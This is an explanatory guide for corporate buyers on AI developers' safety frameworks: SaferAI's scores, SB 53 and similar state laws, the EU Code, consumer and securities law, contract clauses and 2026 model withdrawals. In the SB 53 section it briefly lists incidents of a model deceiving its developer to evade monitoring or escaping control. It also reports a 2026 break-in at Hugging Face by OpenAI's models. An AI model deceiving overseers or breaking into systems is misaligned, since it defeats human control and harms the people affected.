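*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) can help a buyer see how much a framework leaves out, which reading single clauses doesn't show. The study compares twelve published frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It comes from SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management.

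The researchers scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 scores in total. The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. For each score, the researchers quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement, so a buyer who doubts a score can look up the text behind it.

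Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
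| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The 54% figure is probably more useful to a buyer than the low scores. AI risk management is young, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and it may be unfair to expect it to match aviation. A company has less excuse for omitting something that a direct competitor has already put in writing. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for new research.

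Much of the study concerns wording that the six questions are meant to catch. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, and it often wasn't clear who had the final decision. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because words like "severe" and "acceptable" came without a way to measure them. The researchers accept that some flexibility may be sensible when the technology is so uncertain, but it leaves outsiders with little to assess until the danger has arrived.

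They also worried about clauses that refer to competitors. If each company measures its risk against the others, standards could fall everywhere without any company appearing to fall behind. Anthropic's argument for its new structure starts from the same problem, that no developer controls the overall risk, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Neither side has much evidence yet about how developers behave when a rival takes fewer precautions.

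Independent checks were rare. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, the department in a bank or insurer that checks whether other departments follow the rules. Eight scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. This is one of the easier gaps for a procurement team to pursue, since it can ask the vendor who audits compliance with the framework and whom that person reports to.

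The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification when they revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision reflects something the company has learned or removes a promise that had become inconvenient. They conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a means of holding companies to account.

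Buyers should be careful about quoting these scores because they measure what a company has written. A careful developer with a vague framework could score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring was a matter of judgment. The benchmark also comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. Researchers with a different idea of good risk management might have ranked the companies differently.

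The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study, and Google DeepMind has added a lower tier of thresholds, tighter security and a section on governance. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version better overall but called the governance section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and also compares several companies, but it covers safety practices more broadly, so its grades can't simply replace SaferAI's percentages. Of the three frameworks discussed here, only OpenAI's is probably unchanged since SaferAI scored it.

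## What force does the law give to a published commitment?

Until 2026, a developer that broke a promise in its safety framework risked little in the United States beyond harm to its reputation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state can seek penalties from those that don't. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. None of the three laws gives customers a right to sue, and they cover fewer promises than a buyer might assume.

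### Who SB 53 covers

The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The total includes later rounds of training. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

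A bank that only uses a model has no duties under SB 53. Adapting the model with its own data probably wouldn't create any, because the bank itself would have to use enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. A large developer may sell smaller models that fall below that threshold, and the law doesn't require the developer's framework to cover them. A buyer who wants to rely on the framework should therefore ask whether it covers the particular model.

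The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An agent mistakenly paying a customer's suppliers twice would fall well outside this definition.

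### What the developer must publish

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject and then do what it described. The developer decides where to set thresholds and how strong its safeguards must be. The wording of a commitment therefore affects what the developer is legally required to do. If its framework says it will test every new model for biological weapons risks, skipping a test breaks the law, but if the framework says only that it may test them, skipping one probably doesn't.

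The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't define "material", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change qualifies. The rule doesn't prevent it from weakening a commitment as long as it gives a reason. The developer also doesn't have to notify customers or supply a redline. A customer could rely on the old text for up to a month after the company has stopped following it.

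A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the model's release. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outsiders were involved. Developers can include all this in a system card, so many system cards now contain material that the law requires.

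Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years.

### False statements and incidents

SB 53 bans any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also can't mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable at the time. This exception probably protects a developer that ran a careful test and reported the result honestly, even if the test later turns out to be flawed, but it doesn't protect one that reported a test it never ran.

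Because the ban isn't limited to published documents, a developer could also break it by giving a false answer on a customer's questionnaire, provided the answer was about catastrophic risk or the framework. This is a good reason to put such questions in writing and keep the replies.

The ban also gives legal weight to descriptions of current practice. "We monitor all internal use of this model" is either true or false on the day the company says it, but "We aim to monitor all internal use" is much harder to prove false, since the state would have to show that the company had no such aim.

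Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
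- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 would probably have counted only under the last of these, if at all. Ordinary outages, leaks of customer data and corrupted files don't count. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so customers will get only an annual summary, starting in January 2027, that combines the incidents and removes the names.

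### Who can enforce SB 53

The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies to a large frontier developer that makes a banned statement or fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the clause sets no penalty for them if they violate it.

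Only California's Attorney General can bring a case for these penalties. A customer can't sue under SB 53, even if the developer ignored its framework and the customer lost money as a result. However, employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation.

SB 53 doesn't affect customers' rights under other laws, including any claim for breach of contract. California's unfair competition law sometimes lets people who have lost money sue over a business practice that violates another statute. A customer might sue on this basis over a violation of SB 53, but it is unsettled whether a court would allow it, so a buyer shouldn't count on it.

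It is also unclear how strictly California will apply the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. They say California must still decide, among other things, how detailed a framework needs to be, and must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Until that capacity improves, the Attorney General may depend heavily on employees and outside researchers to find out that a developer has broken its commitments.

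### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely follows SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but is stricter in a few places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, including new publication requirements.

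The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right of action, meaning that private parties cannot sue under it. It also leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. After a serious incident, a developer could argue that the customer who deployed the model was responsible, which is another reason for customers to keep good records of their own safeguards.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, becoming the first state to require an independent annual audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Their article also gives New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people, but the final text sets it at 50, so the statutes are the safer source for records of these laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest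 in each other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor may see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Anthropic has made no such commitment for the yearly outside check on its voluntary policy.

In Illinois, the audits and the duty to publish a framework begin on January 1, 2028. Large developers must register with the state from January 1, 2027, and the state will publish a list of registered developers. Buyers can then use the list to check whether a vendor considers itself covered. Like New York, Illinois allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and rules out private lawsuits.

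Customers outside these states can also benefit, because anyone can read what the developers publish. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice.

In the EU, by contrast, a binding law, the AI Act, has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is only for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under that chapter, they commit to adopting a safety framework and keeping such risks acceptable.

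Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Meta still has to comply with the Act. A company that has signed hasn't necessarily published a safety framework. Mistral AI has signed, for example, but METR's index lists it as having no framework.

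Customers see less under the Code than under the state laws. The safety chapter calls for published summaries of frameworks and model reports only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. But according to the summary in *AI Act Documents*, the Code commits signatories to giving information to companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems. The maker of a hospital's transcription tool could ask for this information, and the hospital could ask the maker to pass on what it can.

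| Instrument | In force | Enforcer | What customers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Attorney General | Frameworks, reasons for material changes, transparency reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General; a new state office for registration | The same kinds of document |
| Illinois law | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General; a state agency for registration | The same, plus a list of registered developers and redacted audit reports |
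| EU Code, safety chapter | AI Act duties since August 2, 2025 | European Commission, under the AI Act | List of signatories; summaries in some cases |

### Could federal law displace the state laws?

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act eight days later.

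An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to pass a statute that overrides state law. SB 53 provides that it won't apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. A customer that relies on one of these laws in a governance record should note the date and check the law's status at each renewal.

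### Why one developer can have two frameworks

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", so it matters which document that is. For Anthropic, it is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would reflect what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

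The documents cover different risks. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks, manipulation, or nuclear and radiological weapons. A bank worried about AI-assisted hacking would find Anthropic's legally required commitments in the compliance framework and could miss them if it read only the better-known voluntary policy.

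A company has sensible reasons to keep its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. The law covers a fixed list of risks, and the company may worry about others. The threat of a penalty also encourages the company to limit the compliance framework to commitments it is sure it can meet, while the voluntary policy can include more ambitious ones. OpenAI has a similar pair, its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework.

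The split matters to customers because the most quoted promises may not be enforceable. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 ensures developers can't quietly abandon such commitments. This is true of the compliance framework, since Anthropic must publish and justify material changes to it. But the promise to hold back dangerous models, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026, was in its voluntary policy, so SB 53 probably didn't require the company to explain the change.

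The line between a voluntary policy and a framework under SB 53 isn't perfectly clear. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy qualifies. Anthropic made that argument harder by naming a different document as its framework. But the ban on false statements applies to both documents, so a developer that lied in its voluntary policy about how it manages catastrophic risk could not defend itself by calling the policy voluntary.

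### Safety claims and consumer protection

Older laws also cover safety claims, including many unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people and affect their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

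A company can break this rule with a document it had no duty to publish. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has brought cases against companies that broke promises in their own privacy policies, and the same reasoning could apply to a safety policy. More specific claims carry greater legal risk. "We delete prompts after 30 days" can be checked against the company's systems, while "we take safety seriously" is too vague to test. The rule also applies to a customer that repeats a vendor's claim in its own advertising.

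By early October 2026, a spokesperson had confirmed to CBS News that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over possible risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 15, Curi (2026) reported for Axios, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency had demanded material from OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News also covered the demands in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and details of privacy policies, according to Axios's source, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. With both the marketing and the internal records, the FTC could compare what the companies told the public with what they knew.

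An investigation isn't a finding that either company broke the law, and a customer shouldn't record it as one. If it ends in a settlement or a lawsuit, the published documents could show which safety claims the FTC considered misleading. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but some state consumer protection laws allow private lawsuits. These laws differ on whether a business counts as a consumer.

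### Statements to investors

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the same day the company was pitching its initial public offering, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A public offering subjects a company to further rules on what it says about itself.

To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. If the filing contains a false statement of an important fact when it takes effect, or omits a fact investors needed to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue the company, even if the mistake was honest. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares, who can defend themselves by showing that they investigated the facts with reasonable care. This defense gives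 them a strong incentive to check. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, can also bring its own cases.

A carefully worded commitment can still carry legal risk. Under US Supreme Court precedent, even a sincere opinion, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate", can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Federal law protects many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits, but not forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering.

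These rights belong to investors, so a customer that bought only the service can't use them, however badly the prospectus misdescribed the vendor's safety work. The prospectus is still worth reading because lawyers, auditors and banks have usually reviewed it line by line. Companies protect themselves by warning about everything that might go wrong, so a prospectus tends to be pessimistic, and a long list of risks doesn't mean that the vendor is worse than one that hasn't gone public. But if the sales team says a safeguard is in place and the vendor wrote in the prospectus that it might not be, the buyer should ask the vendor to explain the difference in writing.

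| Statement | Legal hook | Enforcer | Consequence for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm commitment in a compliance framework | SB 53; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 | State attorneys general | The state can penalise a breach, but the customer can't sue under these laws |
| A promise in a voluntary safety policy | Probably no duty to comply under SB 53; consumer protection law if the promise was deceptive | FTC or state authorities | The developer can withdraw it, so the customer needs a contract term |
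| "We are following our framework" | SB 53's ban on false statements | California's Attorney General | Worth getting in writing and keeping |
| Catastrophic-risk results in a system card | SB 53's transparency report and ban on false statements | California's Attorney General | Better evidence than a sales claim, though the developer may redact parts |
| A commitment under the EU Code's safety chapter | EU AI Act | European Commission | Little to read directly; the maker of a tool built on the model may obtain more |
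| A specific safety claim in marketing | FTC Act; state consumer laws | FTC; state authorities; private plaintiffs in some states | Keep a dated copy; any right to sue depends on the state |
| A statement in a prospectus | Federal securities law | Investors; SEC | Useful evidence, but no claim for someone who bought only the service |

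## What can a contract secure that a published policy cannot?

Customers can't sue under the new state laws when a developer breaks its safety framework, and a developer can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time. A contract can give a customer rights of its own, such as direct notice when the policy changes or a refund for ending the contract early. The standard terms that most customers accept include few such rights, so a customer who wants them usually has to negotiate.

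### What the standard terms cover

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, incorporate five other documents: the usage policy, the supported-regions policy, the service-specific terms, a data-processing addendum and the price list. They do not incorporate the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Frontier Compliance Framework. Customers must therefore follow Anthropic's usage policy, but the contract doesn't oblige Anthropic to follow its own safety policy.

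OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework in its clauses on service, security, warranties or liability. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps a five-day window for leaving the contract, according to extracts in *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Customers should check the table's other entries against the version they signed.

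| Subject | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Service comes "as is" | Service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Changes | New terms apply 30 days after posting, or at once if the law has changed | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality; the customer then has five business days to decide to leave |
| Model retirement | No clause in the main terms | The rule on updates may apply |
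| Suspension | Security risk, misuse, legal bar, a material rise in costs or loss of a supplier | Legal requirement, breach by the customer or a security emergency |
| Termination by the vendor | Any reason, with 30 days' notice | Mainly an uncured breach or insolvency |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence and a few other cases |

The liability clauses matter most when a model becomes unavailable. Anthropic excludes liability for the cost of buying a substitute, so a customer that has to switch quickly to a more expensive model can't recover the difference.

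OpenAI's warranty is stronger than anything in Anthropic's terms, but its value depends on what counts as documentation. A user guide almost certainly counts, but a system card might not, so a buyer who relies on a system card should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it does. OpenAI's *Service Terms* offer preview and beta services without a warranty, so customers who try a model early have less protection.

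OpenAI's contract lets a customer terminate if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures. The customer has five business days from the update to do so, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to announce the update, so the deadline is easy to miss. Leaving may also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due immediately unless the customer terminates for cause, and it isn't clear that terminating over an update counts as cause.

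In its terms, Anthropic promises to comply with all laws that apply to providing the service, and SB 53 requires it to comply with its compliance framework. A customer could therefore argue that a breach of the framework is also a breach of contract, and claim damages up to the cap. The argument is untested, and Anthropic could reply that SB 53 regulates how it manages catastrophic risk, not how it provides the service.

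A customer on a cloud platform may have a contract with the developer as well as with the cloud company. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Google's Vertex platform and its September 2024 terms for Amazon Bedrock were both direct agreements between Anthropic and the customer. Customers who hadn't already agreed to the terms online accepted them by starting to use the service. Both versions are old, so a buyer should check what its engineers accept today when they switch a model on, and ask whether the developer's contract or the cloud company's covers suspension and retirement.

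### How an entire-agreement clause works

Most business contracts have an entire-agreement clause, stating that the written contract is the whole agreement. Anthropic's terms "constitute the parties' entire understanding" on the provision and use of its services. OpenAI's current terms also replace "all prior or contemporaneous agreements, communications and understandings", as quoted by ConductAtlas.

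Suppose a bank chose Claude in 2025 because Anthropic had promised to hold back dangerous models, and Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. To claim breach of contract, the bank would have to show that the promise was part of the contract. The contract's list of incorporated documents doesn't include the policy, and its entire-agreement clause excludes anything outside the contract. The bank would probably lose, even if it could prove that it had read the policy and relied on it.

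The clause probably excludes sales emails and due-diligence questionnaire answers for the same reason. A buyer who has obtained written answers about safety should attach the important ones to the contract as a schedule.

An entire-agreement clause usually doesn't protect a company that lied. California law governs Anthropic's standard contracts with customers outside Europe, and California courts generally allow a claim for fraud despite such a clause. But the customer would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or had no regard for whether it was true. A company that sincerely makes a promise and later withdraws it hasn't committed fraud.

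It is better to write the few commitments that matter into the contract as duties than to incorporate the developer's whole safety framework, which rarely works well. If the contract refers to the framework "as updated from time to time", the developer can change the contract by editing a web page. If it refers to a fixed version, the developer would have to run its safety programme under a different text for each customer, and is likely to refuse. Much of the framework also consists of goals, which would be no easier to enforce in a contract than in a published policy.

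These duties should go in an amendment signed by both sides. Because Anthropic can update its standard terms by posting a new version, the amendment should state that it prevails over any later version of those terms.

### The US government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies to buy from, has written the most detailed public example of such duties, clause GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA released the clause in late September 2026 and put it into effect on October 19. It adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its usual regulations before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

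The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. Three of its rules could be useful to any customer.

The vendor must give notice within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes the model's answers worse or more biased, or weakens its guardrails. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) adds that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects found. The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so an agency could use a weakened model for weeks before hearing about it. Still, the rule covers changes to a model that keeps the same name, which a customer might otherwise never notice.

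Before the vendor retires or replaces a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the successor alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement, the vendor only has to notify the agency within five business days of learning of it and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it can. Many suppliers of AI tools, including the maker of the hospital's transcription tool, rely on models whose retirement another company controls.

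The agency can run its own automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. Zava explains that these tests are run on the system as the agency's staff use it, and that the vendor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for them. A test on a separate demonstration copy could miss a fault in the live system's settings or in the documents it draws on. The agency can also suspend its use of the model at any time.

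The clause gives the government enforcement powers that a private contract would usually lack. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, it overrides conflicting vendor policies and click-through terms, and the vendor must report a material violation within 72 hours. Wiley also reported that if the government terminates for cause, the contractor can owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order.

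### What the industry objected to

GSA's first draft, published in March 2026, made the main contractor responsible for every AI provider in its supply chain, according to Jenner & Block's July article, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The article also covers complaints about the draft's scope, its ban on foreign components and the broad licence it gave the government. In June, GSA proposed a second draft that divided suppliers into four roles, each with its own duties.

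The second draft still drew more than 75 comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft departed from normal commercial practice and left unclear when it would apply. The software industry group BSA argued that companies offering a service built on someone else's model probably couldn't comply. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that has only published its weights may have no contract with the companies using them.

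Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that some large companies also disliked a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

GSA accepted much of this. In the final clause, it dropped the four roles, removed most of the language on unbiased principles, and limited the duties passed down the supply chain to subcontractors that handle government data. But in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which nobody has defined. A private buyer can leave that right out of its contract.

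The complaint about control of the model is harder for a private buyer to avoid. A software supplier can't give the buyer 30 days with a successor model if the developer gives the supplier only 10 days, and a sensible supplier won't promise to. The buyer can instead ask for a copy of the developer's notice and a date by which the supplier will have tested the replacement.

### Which promises a vendor might accept

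Even public bodies rarely negotiate much in their AI contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of their provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3% addressed transparency. A bank signing a large multi-year order has a reasonable chance of getting changes, but a small company paying by credit card will probably get none.

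| Subject of the published promise | Possible contract duty | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the safety framework | Email the customer when a new version appears | Probably acceptable, since the text is public anyway |
| Safety incidents | Tell the customer about incidents that affect its data or service | Often acceptable for data breaches, harder for anything else |
| Tests and outside reviews | Provide existing reports or summaries on request | Probably acceptable if the customer keeps them confidential |
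| Holding back or withdrawing a model | Let the customer leave with a refund | Possible for large orders |

The burden or risk to the vendor explains most of these responses. OpenAI's agreement already offers customers a copy of its latest security audit reports once a year, so adding a summary of an outside safety review would be a small step. Sharing full results from biological weapons tests would be riskier, because they could help an attacker and the vendor can't control every customer's files.

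Vendors have reason to be wary of a broad duty to report incidents. Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, and a notice sent to thousands of customers is effectively public. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, can also face legal problems if it tells some people important news before others. A duty limited to incidents that affect the customer's own data or service avoids many of these problems.

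A vendor will almost certainly refuse some requests. It is unlikely to guarantee that a model is safe, since nobody knows how to test for every failure. It is also unlikely to accept unlimited liability for a service that may cost a few thousand dollars a month. And it will resist keeping an old model running indefinitely, because old models take up computing power that newer ones could use.

A developer won't give up the right to withdraw a model on safety grounds, and a customer shouldn't want it to. If withdrawing a dangerous model meant paying damages to every customer, the developer would have a financial reason to keep it running. A right to end the contract with a refund protects the customer's money and puts much less pressure on the developer to do that.

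### Sample wording

The three clauses below are only illustrations, and a lawyer should adapt them to the contract and the governing law. "Listed Commitments" means the published promises that the customer has copied into a schedule.

> **Illustration 1: policy changes.** Vendor will email Customer within 10 business days after it publishes a new version of its safety framework, and will identify any change that removes or weakens a Listed Commitment.

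> **Illustration 2: replacement models.** Before Vendor retires a Model that Customer uses, Vendor will give Customer access to the successor alongside that Model for at least 30 days. If the law or an urgent safety risk makes this impossible, Vendor will give as much notice as it reasonably can.

> **Illustration 3 (exit).** Customer may terminate the affected order within 60 days after receiving notice that (a) Vendor has removed or weakened a Listed Commitment, or (b) Vendor's withdrawal of a Model or a government order has prevented Customer from using that Model for more than 10 consecutive days. Vendor will refund prepaid fees for unused services, and no unpaid minimum commitment will become due.

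The first clause is easier for a vendor to accept because it leaves the vendor free to change its policy. The second uses GSA's 30-day period but omits "reasonable efforts", so a vendor may try to put those words back. The third gives the customer 60 days to decide, compared with five business days in OpenAI's agreement, and also covers the minimum commitment. Vendors will probably object most to paying a refund after a government order, since the order may not be their fault.

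### How these terms would have worked in 2026

Customers of Anthropic faced three interruptions or threatened interruptions in 2026, each with a different cause.

Early in the year, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence contractors had to plan for doing Pentagon work without Claude, although Anthropic was still willing to serve them. A clause that applied only when the vendor withdrew a model wouldn't have helped them, so the third illustration also mentions government orders. Anthropic's standard terms let customers leave at any time but don't provide for a refund of money already committed.

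The government's position also changed over the year. GSA's first draft clause followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called a "very public breakup" with Anthropic. Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that by late October GSA was expanding an agreement that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage. A contractor that had removed Claude from all its systems in March, including those with no connection to the Pentagon, might have regretted the decision.

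The second interruption was more sudden. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers didn't get them back until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic's terms let it immediately suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses. GSA's 30 days with a successor model would have helped little either, because a vendor can't keep offering a model that the government has ordered it to withdraw.

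The outage lasted 19 days. A customer whose contract included the clause in the third illustration could have terminated from the eleventh day and recovered its prepaid fees, but it would still have needed another model as soon as the outage began.

In the third case, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause leaves customers with the models they already use, but it can disrupt a project that depends on the next one. Neither Anthropic's standard terms nor the three illustrations entitle a customer to a model that the developer hasn't released. A customer should therefore avoid promising its own clients features that only a future model could provide.

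Anthropic's own safety decisions caused two of these three cases. It refused to drop its limits on military use, and it paused new releases. OpenAI made a similar decision when it delayed Astra. A customer that picks a developer for its caution should expect that caution to disrupt supply occasionally and budget for it.

### Planning for an exit

Retirements are a good place to start because they are more predictable than withdrawals. Zava recommends listing every model the company's contracts and software depend on, along with its retirement date. On September 30, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of its Sonnet model on November 30, giving them 61 days' notice. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to shut down the same day. A company that used the dashboard to compare possible replacements would have had to rebuild its tests while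 changing models.

A company should keep its own copy of its test cases, with the answers it considers acceptable, so that it can run the same cases on a replacement model and compare errors, speed and cost. For an agent that pays invoices, the tests should also include requests it ought to refuse, since a new model may be more or less cautious.

For important work, the company should approve a second model before it needs one. A model from a different developer protects against a dispute involving only the first developer, and a cloud platform that hosts both can make switching easier. But the second model may not help if the government restricts the most advanced models from several companies at once. For simple tasks, an older or less capable model could be a safer backup. An open-weight model that the company runs itself is harder for anyone else to switch off, but the company then has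 to provide its own safeguards and security.

The second model needs its own checks on data retention and contract terms. A bank that negotiated special privacy terms with one developer could otherwise find during an outage that it isn't allowed to send the same data to the other. It also helps to run some real work through the second model every few months, because an untested connection may fail when the company needs it.

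The hospital can only ask the maker of its transcription tool which model would take over, how long the switch would take and whether the maker has tried it. If there is no second model, the hospital's plan may be to have staff type the notes until the tool works again.

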